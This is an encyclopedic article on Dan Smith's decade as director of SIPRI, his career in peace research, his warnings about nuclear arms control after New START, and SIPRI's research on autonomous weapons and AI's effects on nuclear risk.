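# Dan Smith as director of SIPRI, 2015–2025, and Smith's warnings about AI and nuclear risk

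## Dan Smith's career and the directorship of SIPRI

Dan Smith (born 1951) is a British peace researcher who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from September 2015 to September 2025. The Swedish parliament founded SIPRI in 1966 as an independent institute for the study of conflict, armaments and arms control. Its researchers use public sources, not secret intelligence, to produce annual estimates of nuclear arsenals, arms transfers, arms-industry revenues and military spending. State secrecy and misleading official reporting make such figures hard to obtain, so journalists and diplomats rely heavily on SIPRI's. The institute featured in more than 69,300 news articles in 2024, according to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2024* (2025). The director comments publicly when the estimates are released and writes the introduction to the SIPRI Yearbook, the institute's annual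 volume on armaments, disarmament and international security. Smith's warnings about nuclear weapons, and later about artificial intelligence (AI), reached a very large audience through this post.

Named researchers compile SIPRI's data. Pieter Wezeman and four colleagues, for example, compiled the arms-transfer figures for 2023. The Yearbook's introduction is the director's own reading of the year. Smith's first was *Introduction* (Smith, 2016), and his last opened the 2025 Yearbook. In the Dutch summary of that Yearbook (SIPRI, 2025), his name appears above a chapter on international stability, human security and the nuclear challenge.

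### From campaigning to research

Smith studied English literature at Cambridge and came into politics through a 1972 student sit-in against the exam system. In June 1973, having just graduated, he became national organiser of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), the British movement against nuclear weapons. CND had been very big around 1960, but by 1973 it had four or five thousand members and four office staff in two rooms. The general secretary retired that autumn, and Smith, who had just turned 22, got the job. *The Peace Policy Maker* (Tønnesson, 2020) is the source for this account. Stein Tønnesson was Smith's successor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), so the interview is friendly, and much of it rests on Smith's memory alone.

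CND's pamphlets, as Smith saw it, appealed mainly to people who already agreed with CND. That had some use for recruitment, but it would not win over an open-minded reader with questions. During 1974 and 1975 he and his colleagues wrote new pamphlets, fact sheets and briefings that relied on facts and arguments. He also judged that CND would not become a mass movement again any time soon and had better build support in parliament, so he wrote a monthly briefing for MPs. (The forecast was wrong, as he admits. By the beginning of 1980 CND was a mass movement again.)

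Through this work he met defence researchers, including David Holloway, an expert on Soviet strategy, and Mary Kaldor, then at a research unit at Sussex University. Smith wrote a pamphlet with them and Robin Cook, later Britain's foreign secretary. Kaldor helped with his first research proposal, and four decades later she sat on the SIPRI board that appointed him. The proposal won a grant, and in January 1976 Smith left CND's staff for full-time research. He says he moved because research was the part of the CND job he had liked and was good at.

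Smith stayed in the movement as an unpaid officer, chairing European Nuclear Disarmament, a campaign for a continent free of nuclear weapons, in 1981–82 and serving as vice chair of CND from 1984 to 1987. CND by then employed 40 or 50 people, and Smith looked after its internal organisation, including job descriptions, terms of employment and grievance procedures. In 1983 he and Michael Kidron began a series of atlases of war and peace, because Smith thought experts were usually bad at communicating with everyone else and that many readers need maps and graphics. Through these years he had a precarious income from grants and publishing, which included three crime novels. According to the World Economic Forum profile *Dan Smith*, he joined the Transnational Institute in Amsterdam as associate director in 1988 and became its director in 1991. By then he had decided that his ideal job would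 be running a small peace research institute.

### PRIO and International Alert

Smith became director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) in April 1993 and found the institute weaker than he had realised. About two thirds of its income came from a single grant from one Norwegian ministry, and only two of its five permanent research posts were filled by someone actually working there. Almost at once, he also had to fend off a proposal to merge PRIO with two other Oslo institutes, which was justified on grounds of efficiency.

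Later in the decade PRIO learned that its core grant would shrink. Smith and the administrative director, Helga Løtuft, began budgeting from what the institute ought to be doing rather than what it already did. They worked out how many posts that would take and what each would cost, and ended up with a plan for a big expansion on a smaller grant. Researchers, including the director, now had to raise a large part of their own salaries from outside funders. In exchange, junior researchers became eligible for permanent contracts, which Smith thinks may have been unprecedented in Norway. He regarded this as less dramatic than it looked, since an institute that runs out of money lays people off whatever their contracts say, but it showed younger staff that PRIO was committed to them. He recalls about nine researchers when he arrived and more than thirty when he left in 2001. Tønnesson, a PRIO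 insider, supports part of this account, saying that PRIO had worried a foreign director would lack a Norwegian network but that Smith's big fundraising success was with the Norwegian foreign ministry.

Smith attributes that success to the ministry's interest in research as evidence for policy. In his view, a long scholarly report is useful as background, but the decisive influence usually comes from a conversation and a two-page note in simple English. The note should stress the recommendations and show that evidence supports them; the official can then ask somebody more junior to check the full report. The people worth reaching don't have time to read anything longer. He concedes that policymakers often do not want to admit that an idea came from an outside researcher, which makes influence hard to document, and that formal impact assessment can turn into box-ticking.

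Smith told Tønnesson that Nils Petter Gleditsch, the PRIO researcher who had first brought him to the institute, had been wrong for years about climate change and insecurity. Smith's objection was that Gleditsch derived trends from the past, when the whole point about climate change is that the future will differ from it. This position is defensible but risky, because someone who discounts the historical record has less to check a forecast against. That risk is also relevant to Smith's warnings about dangers that have little or no track record.

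Johan Galtung, one of PRIO's founders, fell out with Smith over NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbia, which Galtung opposed. In about 2000, Galtung complained that PRIO had turned into a security studies institute. Smith thought this unfair, since PRIO was then running dialogue projects in the Balkans and Cyprus, but he regrets that those projects never became part of PRIO's mainstream. He had expected his most lasting legacy there to be engagement with policy, and was surprised that it was stronger academic research.

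Before his next post, Smith led a study of peacebuilding by Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, which produced a database of around 350 projects. Many did not fit a single category, so he concluded that the usual image of a peacebuilder's "toolbox" was too rigid. He proposed a painter's palette instead, with methods mixed to suit each conflict.

In December 2003 he became secretary general of International Alert, a London-based peacebuilding organisation that works in conflict zones. It too was in trouble, with an annual shortfall of £200,000 to £400,000. Smith made some staff redundant in 2005 and then oversaw a long expansion, from about 75 or 80 staff to around 215 and from 16 or 17 countries to 26. According to SIPRI's biography, *Dan Smith*, he also served on the advisory group of the UN Peacebuilding Fund during this period, chairing it in 2010–11, and was a part-time professor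 at the University of Manchester from 2014.

### SIPRI in 2015

In 2014 SIPRI's Governing Board announced that the director, the development economist Tilman Brück, would leave on 30 June and that the board's chairman, Göran Lennmarker, was resigning. It also commissioned an outside expert to review the whole institute. In its statement (SIPRI 2014), the board praised Brück for restructuring SIPRI and overcoming "a severe financial crisis", and the only reason it gave for his departure was that he wanted to spend more time on research. Smith says more bluntly that the director and chairman stepped down by mutual agreement to end a crisis, and that the structural weaknesses remained. He learned this during his job interview in January 2015. He also found that the staff were very eager to put things right.

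The accounts in SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2014* (2015) show deficits of about 1.6 million Swedish kronor (SEK) in 2013 and 0.8 million in 2014, on a yearly income of 52 to 54 million. The losses were small relative to income but used up more than a third of the institute's reserves. Management blamed a dip in fundraising during the change of leadership and the lingering costs of the 2013 restructuring. SIPRI also phased out its North America office, and its collective agreements on fixed-term research staff lapsed and had to be renegotiated. This looks to me more like a loss of leadership and of some of the staff's confidence than like insolvency, which fits Smith's description reasonably well.

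Ian Anthony, a SIPRI programme director, ran the institute for more than a year before Smith became its ninth director on 1 September 2015, so some of the recovery predates Smith. SIPRI ended 2015 with a surplus of 1.4 million SEK, but Smith cautioned in its *Annual Report for 2015* (2016) that most of it had already gone on renovations. He wrote that he had only the broad outlines of a strategy so far, and called 2016, SIPRI's fiftieth anniversary, a "year of reflection" on where the institute should go.

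### Growth on project money

According to SIPRI, its Governing Board makes the strategic decisions on research, organisation and finance. The Swedish government appoints the board's chair. Smith worked under three chairs: the diplomats Sven-Olof Petersson and Jan Eliasson, and the former prime minister Stefan Löfven.

SIPRI roughly doubled its income under those boards. The table gives the figures in millions of SEK, not adjusted for inflation, from SIPRI's *Annual Review 2015* (2016), the 2024 review and the *Annual Review 2025* (2026).

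| Year | Total income | Core grant from the Swedish state | Outside project funding | Staff costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 | 29.3 | +1.4 |
| 2023 | 112.9 | 28.4 | 83.5 | 70.3 | −4.6 |
| 2024 | 104.5 | 28.4 | 71.8 | 75.7 | −6.0 |
| 2025 | 112.6 | 28.4 | 78.9 | 75.4 | +1.8 |

Almost all of the growth came from project grants. The core grant, which pays for the director's office and other staff outside projects, has stayed the same since 2018, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report 2023*, so inflation in the early 2020s cut its real value. Its share of income fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 27 per cent in 2024. Sweden's foreign ministry also reduced its separate strategic funding from 32.5 million SEK in 2022 to 20 million in 2023 and 15 million in 2024. In response, SIPRI created a unit to help researchers find and win outside grants, according to its *Annual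 Report for 2024*. Smith took a very similar approach at PRIO in the 1990s, with the same weakness that salaries continue after a project ends. SIPRI ran deficits in 2023 and 2024, Smith's last two full years. It had a surplus in 2025, when Smith was director for about eight months and his successor for four.

Public attention grew faster than the budget. SIPRI's nuclear-forces data drew coverage from over 1,100 media outlets in June 2015, shortly before Smith arrived, and the June 2024 launch of the equivalent data drew more than 8,200 citations in its first week. The two counts may not use the same method, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 surely made nuclear arsenals much more newsworthy. Still, the audience for the director's June statements was several times larger at the end of the decade than at the start.

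SIPRI's research agenda also widened under Smith. Löfven credited him with broadening it to cover emerging technologies, socio-economic development and environmental change, although the broadening began earlier. SIPRI started its security and development programme in late 2013 and held the first Stockholm Forum, its annual conference on the subject, in March 2014. Smith has said that this new balance between development and traditional arms research attracted him to the post. Research on autonomous weapons began in early 2015, also before he arrived. Under Smith, side projects became standing programmes. By 2024 SIPRI had one on the governance of AI and another on food, peace and security, neither of which appears in its review for 2015. It also published regularly on climate, cyber risk and outer space. The Stockholm Forum grew from just over 200 participants in 2015 to 350 in 2024.

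Galtung's old complaint about PRIO has since been made about SIPRI. *SIPRI’s ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security* (2025), by the peace researcher Jan Oberg and published by The Transnational, accuses the institute of abandoning peace research for a security agenda full of weapons, and calls its claim to independence "extremely deceptive" in view of its funding. The complaint about funding has a factual basis. In 2015 the core grant and project grants from Swedish government agencies together made up about 65 per cent of SIPRI's income, and Smith himself describes the institute's job as giving the Swedish government and others firm evidence for policy choices. Dependence on state money could well influence which questions SIPRI studies. It is a weaker reason to distrust the arms data, because SIPRI publishes its databases with their sources and methods, so anyone can check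 them. SIPRI has also counted weapons since its founding, and its work on local peacebuilding and climate under Smith moved it, if anything, towards peace research.

### The succession

SIPRI's directors serve five-year terms, and Smith's second ended in September 2025. On 5 March that year, SIPRI (2025) named Karim Haggag as its tenth director, to start on 8 September. Haggag had spent 25 years in Egypt's diplomatic service, where his work included arms control and Middle East security, and was teaching at the American University in Cairo. He took over on schedule and addressed a security conference in Seoul by video that day as SIPRI's director.

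Smith remained in Sweden as an independent consultant, writing on international security and helping to arrange dialogue between parties in conflict. He is a non-resident senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, and UNIDIR's profile *Dan Smith* lists "geostrategy and the new arms race" among his current interests. He is also a visiting professor at Nagasaki University, according to Doha Forum's *Dan Smith*.

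## Warnings about nuclear arsenals and arms control, 2016–2025

Smith introduced ten editions of the SIPRI Yearbook during a decade in which the United States and Russia gave up most of the treaties that had limited their nuclear forces. When he took over in 2015, three important agreements were still in force. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, capped each side's deployed strategic (long-range) warheads at 1,550 and provided for inspections and data exchanges.

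The world's total inventory was also still falling, as it had since the cold war. In *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, his last Yearbook introduction, Smith (2025) put the total at around 64,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,240 at the start of 2025. By then, though, he thought the era of reductions was ending.

### The loss of the treaties

Smith dated the crisis in US–Russian arms control to well before the full-scale war in Ukraine. His 2025 introduction refers readers to the opening chapter of the 2019 Yearbook for an account of how it began. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (Haggag 2026), the first Yearbook introduction by Smith's successor, traces the erosion back further, to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic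 Missile Treaty in 2002.

Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START for five years within days of Biden's inauguration in 2021. But the treaty allowed only one extension, so it would expire in February 2026, and any limits after that would need a new agreement.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made such an agreement much less likely. Smith later wrote that confrontation between the great powers, including nuclear threats, had returned to an intensity not seen since the cold war. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but said that Russia would keep to its numerical limits. On-site inspections had already stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted, according to *Nukes Without Limits*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. So for its last three years, the treaty consisted mostly of each side's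 promise to keep to the limits, which neither could check by inspection.

China's arsenal was growing at the same time, by SIPRI's estimate from 500 warheads in January 2024 to 600 a year later. SIPRI's press release for the launch of the 2025 Yearbook that June, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), quoted Smith as warning of an arms race "that carries much more risk and uncertainty than the last one". He was a bit more cautious in the Yearbook's introduction, where he wrote that the signs pointed to a new race whose risks "are likely to be more diverse and more serious". He treated the recent growth in usable arsenals as one sign among several and pointed out that it was small. China and India had together added an estimated 108 warheads in a year, about 1 per cent of the world's military stockpiles and fewer than other states had retired and dismantled.

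### How the total can fall while usable arsenals grow

SIPRI's total inventory includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, nearly all of them American or Russian. The military stockpile includes only warheads that armed forces could use. The total therefore falls whenever the United States and Russia dismantle old warheads faster than the nine nuclear-armed states add new ones, even if the military stockpile is growing.

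The table's estimates for 2024 come from a SIPRI table reprinted in PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2*, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from the Yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

| Warheads in January | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military stockpiles | 9,585 | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,820 | 2,627 | 2,442 |
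| Total inventory | 12,405 | 12,241 | 12,187 |

Between January 2025 and January 2026, stockpiles rose by 131 warheads and the number of retired warheads fell by 185, so the total fell by 54. The year before, stockpiles had risen by only 29 and retired warheads had fallen by 193, so the total fell by 164. The long decline appears close to stopping. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years because dismantlement is slowing while deployment of new weapons is speeding up.

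The latest figures look less dramatic when broken down by country. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 additional stockpiled warheads, China for 20, and India and North Korea for 10 each, so growth outside Russia was only 40 warheads. Some of the Russian increase reflects new launchers, but it is largely a reassessment, because Kristensen and Korda changed their estimate of how many warheads Russia assigns to its shorter-range forces. A reporting change also affects the count of retired warheads, since the 2026 figure includes 80 retired French warheads for which SIPRI gave no number a year earlier. Without them, the total would have fallen by 134, fairly close to the previous year's fall of 164.

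These figures are all estimates, which SIPRI revises every year. Its 2026 data replace all its earlier figures, so comparing headline numbers from old press releases can be misleading. The uncertainty is also large compared with the annual changes. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at approximately 4,600 warheads, while SIPRI's figure is 4,400. That difference of 200 is larger than the estimated worldwide increase for the year.

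SIPRI counted 3,912 deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, in January 2025, and 4,012 a year later. Russia accounts for 78 of the additional 100, mainly because SIPRI revised its estimate. About 2,100 of the deployed warheads were on high operational alert on ballistic missiles in 2025, and between 2,100 and 2,200 in 2026. Nearly all of these were Russian or American. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but SIPRI now thinks that up to 34 may be deployed, and that India may occasionally put about 12 on a submarine. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for China rests partly on what US officials have told the researchers privately.

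The growth rate of China's arsenal is also uncertain. In 2025 SIPRI reported that China had been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2023. The next year's estimate rose by only 20, from 600 to 620. The smaller increase could reflect a real slowdown or the limits of the method. Outsiders estimate arsenals from launchers and the material available for warheads, neither of which directly shows how many warheads a country has assembled. Either way, 100 a year is not a reliable basis for projections.

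### Why a three-way limit is so difficult

During his first term, US President Donald Trump wanted China included in any new arms control agreement, and he called for this again after returning to office in 2025. Smith thought there was "something to be said for that" while China's arsenal was growing, but he expected it to make an agreement harder to reach. He wrote that a balanced deal is already complicated between two sides and that the geometry "becomes fiendish" with three.

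Smith starts from what each government is likely to refuse. The United States regards both Russia and China as adversaries, so it will probably not let their combined forces seriously outweigh its own. Russia and China will probably refuse to be treated as one side, and each will object to a limit that leaves it far below the United States.

These demands conflict. For example, if all three countries accept New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, Russia and China each equal the United States, but together they have 3,100, twice the US number. If the United States gets 3,100 to match them combined, it has twice as many as either one. If each country will tolerate being outweighed by the same fixed ratio, the smallest ratio that works is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. With a US limit of 1,550, Russia and China would get about 1,100 each, and every government would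 have to defend at home a treaty that left it outweighed by roughly 40 per cent. A treaty between two countries avoids this problem because equal limits satisfy both.

Russia and China may not act together in a war, and Smith has long been wary of assuming that they would. In his introduction to the 2023 Yearbook, he criticised Western politicians and commentators for treating the relationship as more uniform than it is. In 2025 he called it predominantly cooperative, with clear differences in agenda, standing and trajectory. But US planners are unlikely to stake their country's security on those differences, so the combined Russian and Chinese total will probably still drive the US position.

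The Five-Power Naval Limitation Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for an arms treaty with more than two sides. It limited large warships to about 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 300,000 for Japan, and about 200,000 each for France and Italy. Smith considered it a weak guide because those five countries had just won a war as allies, whereas today's three great powers include open adversaries. He also expected China and Russia to reject a permanently lower ceiling like Japan's, which was 60 per cent of the British and American limits.

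The remaining six arsenals complicate the count further. Russia might insist on adding British and French warheads to the American total. The United States might then make a similar argument about North Korea, and China about India, which would bring in Pakistan. Israel's officially unacknowledged arsenal is a major grievance for the Arab states and Iran, and each of the great powers wants good relations with some of them.

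Smith noted that France's nuclear force is independent, while Britain's relies wholly on the United States for maintenance and support. He thought French weapons could take on a wider European role, but that this would depend on French politics, particularly the 2027 presidential election. Since he wrote, Britain and France have declared, in July 2025, that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and announced that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. These changes make Europe a harder case for arms control because they give Russia a better argument for counting British and French weapons alongside those of the United States.

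### The expiry of New START

In early 2025 Smith saw no sign that either side was negotiating to renew or replace New START, or wanted to. He was right about the outcome, but on 22 September 2025 Putin did propose that both countries informally keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. Trump at first called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. At talks in Abu Dhabi, officials had reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement, which Putin's spokesman confirmed but US officials did not.

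No treaty has replaced it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. Russia could drop this unilateral policy at any time, and it does not include inspections or data exchanges.

Daryl Kimball complained in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that negotiations had still not begun ten months after Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, apparently because Trump insisted. In a joint declaration, they repeated the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according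 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

Smith wrote in 2025 that Trump's interest in nuclear reductions might be genuine and might open up the agenda, but that Trump might also try and fail, or offer terms that China and Russia could not accept. So far Trump has only got the subject onto a summit agenda. Kimball was unimpressed even by the promised dialogue, because the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

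China's position has barely changed. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, ruled out joining negotiations "at this stage", arguing that the two largest nuclear powers must cut first. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Cole (2026) that he thought China had done well at Shenzhen by avoiding a three-way negotiation that it considers unfair.

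In 2025 SIPRI expected both countries to put more warheads on their strategic missiles after the treaty lapsed, unless they agreed a new cap. It is too early to test this forecast, because the latest estimates are for January 2026, a few weeks before the treaty expired. In February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States could deploy warheads it holds in reserve if the president decided to. The end of the treaty will also make the forecast harder to check, because the official declarations that SIPRI's researchers used for US and Russian strategic forces have stopped.

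### The case against the warnings

US officials do not accept that New START's expiry was a loss. DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", according to RFE/RL (2026). He also objected, fairly, that New START did not cover tactical weapons. SIPRI estimates that Russia has nearly 1,800 of these shorter-range warheads and the United States about 200. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said Russia was violating it, DW (2026) reported.

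Smith had already conceded part of this in 2025, when he wrote that US–Russian arms control might survive only on changed terms. Haggag answers that more warheads would not make the United States safer and would only raise the risk for everyone. He offers little argument for this, and a US planner worried about fighting Russia and China at once would not accept it. His stronger point is that inspections and data exchanges made each side's forces more predictable, and that governments tend to plan for the worst when they know less about a rival's arsenal. But New START had already lost much of this benefit by 2023. Reviving inspections would have required a new political bargain, which Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits did not provide.

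According to SIPRI's 2025 press release, even 1,500 Chinese warheads in 2035, the highest projection, would equal only about a third of the current Russian or US stockpile, though for the United States the share would be closer to two fifths. SIPRI's 2026 release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, puts 1,000 warheads in 2030 at about a quarter. China is therefore far from parity, and its demand that Russia and the United States cut first is not absurd. But the United States worries about the Russian and Chinese stockpiles combined, which are already 36 per cent larger than its own and would be 46 per cent larger if China had 1,000 warheads. Meanwhile, the United States has six times as many warheads as China. Both governments can therefore truthfully claim to be outweighed, which is an example of Smith's three-way problem.

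SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 China already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but it is less clear how many contain missiles. According to the 2026 press release, China is loading "hundreds of missiles" into its three new silo fields. The chapter behind the release, which is the better source on such details, cites a US Defense Department assessment of more than 100, with no public evidence that any carry nuclear warheads.

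Nuclear-armed governments usually say they are modernizing their arsenals by replacing old weapons before they wear out. Some of the evidence fits that description better than it fits a rapid buildup. The US stockpile has stayed at about 3,700 warheads, and a large increase in Russian tactical warheads that the United States predicted in 2020 has not happened. Both countries are also struggling to replace the weapons they have. The new US land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost projection, so its predecessor will have to serve until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its test launches.

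Kristensen and Korda reply that the programmes go well beyond maintenance, since several states are enlarging their stockpiles and most are deploying new kinds of weapon. Smith replied that the new race may be more about quality than quantity. He expected countries to compete in areas such as missile defence, quantum sensing and AI, where it is hard to tell who is ahead and the old numerical limits would no longer be enough. This is plausible, and it explains how a race could be under way while warhead counts hardly change. It also makes the claim that there is a race much harder to refute, because flat counts are no longer evidence against it. The increases in China, India and North Korea, together with the French decision, are better evidence of competition than the US or Russian totals.

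Smith was also concerned about countries without nuclear weapons. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the nuclear-armed states since the cold war. He considered this a relative success given the fears of the 1970s, but he saw new debates about nuclear status in Europe, the Middle East and Northeast Asia. No new state has acquired the bomb since he wrote. European governments have instead sought the protection of existing arsenals. Britain plans to buy aircraft that can carry US nuclear bombs, and Germany wants arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. In May 2026 an NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

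Smith did not think that smaller countries could restart reductions without the three great powers. In the meantime, he proposed modest measures: better public understanding of nuclear risk, more training for diplomats in arms control, and limited steps such as hotlines, greater transparency and pledges of no first use. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have each since reduced their transparency or kept it low.

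## SIPRI's work on military AI and autonomous weapons under Smith

SIPRI's research on military AI under Smith began with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It later expanded to decision-support systems, which gather, filter or interpret information, or suggest options, for a human who decides. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a June 2025 report by Blanchard and Bruun, includes examples of both. The American Patriot air-defence system is an autonomous weapon system when in "auto-fire" mode. Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") is a decision-support system that reportedly recommends targets in Gaza from combined intelligence data, while a human operator formally authorises the strikes.

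An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore consist mainly of limits set beforehand on the types of target, the area and the length of the operation, plus some means of switching the weapon off. With decision support, users need to be able to challenge a wrong answer and have time to do so. But people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement (automation bias), and armed forces want these systems partly for their speed. An operator who approves recommendations in quick succession may in effect be supervising an autonomous weapon. The same equipment can also be used either way, as with the Patriot, which in manual mode leaves the decision to fire to its operator.

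The laws of war also raise different questions about autonomous weapons and decision support. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful, and that judgement can go out of date if civilians move into the area. With decision support, the question is how far a commander may rely on software in making the judgement. A UN expert group in Geneva has dealt with autonomous weapons since 2016, but decision support has no equivalent forum. Blanchard and Bruun thought governments could reasonably add decision support to the existing talks, start a separate process or do nothing specific. Their evidence favours a separate process, because the Geneva group's mandate covers only weapons that act without human intervention, while decision support can shape an attack much earlier, when staff draw up the target lists.

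### Mapping autonomy and setting limits

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2013, but most were still trying to work out what "autonomy" meant, according to SIPRI's introductory paper, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016). SIPRI published the full study in November 2017 to show diplomats and campaigners how the technology worked and how fast it was advancing, with concrete examples of where concerns might begin. The researchers identified at least 381 autonomous systems for defence purposes, 175 of them in weapon systems, according to UNA-UK (2018), Britain's United Nations association. UNA-UK added that most were remote-controlled drones. A drone that steers itself but fires only on a pilot's command is not an autonomous weapon system, so 175 is not the number of weapons that choose their own targets.

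SIPRI then turned to how much control humans should keep. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which identifies practical elements of human control. On releasing the report, SIPRI (2020) emphasised that humans must control life-or-death decisions in war. The institute also made a film on the subject that year. In SIPRI's description, published by Eurasia Review as *New SIPRI Reflection Film On Limits On Autonomy In Weapons Systems* (2020), its experts say that autonomy will never remove humans from decisions completely, but may widen the distance between a decision and its consequences. Considering that distance is more useful than asking whether there is "a human in the loop", because some human always designs, deploys and activates the weapon, but how well that person can foresee what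 it will do varies. A year later, SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) examined which limits existing law already sets, a question that was largely unsettled.

### AI and nuclear risk: the view in 2019–20

In May 2019 SIPRI published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, with contributions from 14 Euro-Atlantic experts, among them Boulanin, Amadae and Avin. Volumes on East Asia and South Asia followed in October 2019 and April 2020. The Euro-Atlantic contributors agreed that AI could transform many areas of warfare. But the risks were not necessarily new, according to SIPRI's announcement of the volume, *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019). On this view, AI made familiar cold war dangers worse, so "solutions already exist". That inference is too quick, because the cold war's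 solutions included treaties that limited missiles, which inspectors can count, unlike software.

The project ended in June 2020 with a synthesis by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. They first collected open-source evidence on the AI plans of eight nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. They then drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, where AI experts, scholars and arms control practitioners debated how a crisis might unfold. Secrecy seriously limited the evidence. No government had published much about AI in its nuclear forces, and for North Korea the researchers relied heavily on articles in university journals. Workshops are a good way to collect informed opinion from rival countries, but they cannot establish how likely a scenario is,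 and the researchers called their own scenarios speculative.

The report's main subject was strategic stability, in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. This depends on each side's confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Boulanin and colleagues thought AI could increase that confidence by making early warning faster and more reliable, protecting nuclear forces against cyberattack and breakdown, and helping to build delivery systems that are harder to destroy. AI could also improve crisis simulations and help inspectors verify arms control agreements, for instance by analysing satellite images.

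The report also identified four destabilizing uses: finding an enemy's submarines, improving conventional weapons that can hit nuclear forces, strengthening missile defences, and delivering nuclear weapons from autonomous vehicles. Submarine detection had drawn the most attention. Missile submarines are the most survivable nuclear weapons because they are hard to find, and some analysts feared that swarms of cheap autonomous vessels would find them. Naval specialists were extremely sceptical, because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. The report accepted this for the open ocean but pointed out that autonomous vessels could watch the narrow passages through which submarines reach their patrol areas. That would matter most to China, France, India and Britain, which have only a few missile submarines.

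AI could also do damage before anyone deployed it. Governments cannot easily judge what an adversary's software can do, so a rival's investment in AI might be enough to make a government fear for its second-strike capability. It might then rush its own AI into service, build more nuclear weapons, abandon a no-first-use pledge, put its forces on higher alert or even automate its launch orders. The paper described full automation as unlikely in any major nuclear power but did not rule it out for North Korea.

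Workshop participants disagreed about how easily an AI error could start a nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report a warning of nuclear attack that turned out to be false. Some participants feared that a modern operator would trust a machine-learning system too much to do the same. A Russian expert answered that such alarms "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert cross-check several independent systems before acting. Others doubted that poorer or less secure states would be as careful. But India, Pakistan and North Korea reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor operationally deployed weapons at the time, so a false alarm there seemed unlikely to lead to a launch outside a deep crisis or war.

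Boulanin and colleagues concluded in the report that it was too early to determine AI's net effect on stability. They found it hard to imagine AI alone being the decisive trigger for nuclear use, and thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. SIPRI's press release had a blunter headline, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, but it also quoted Petr Topychkanov, a co-author, warning against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing.

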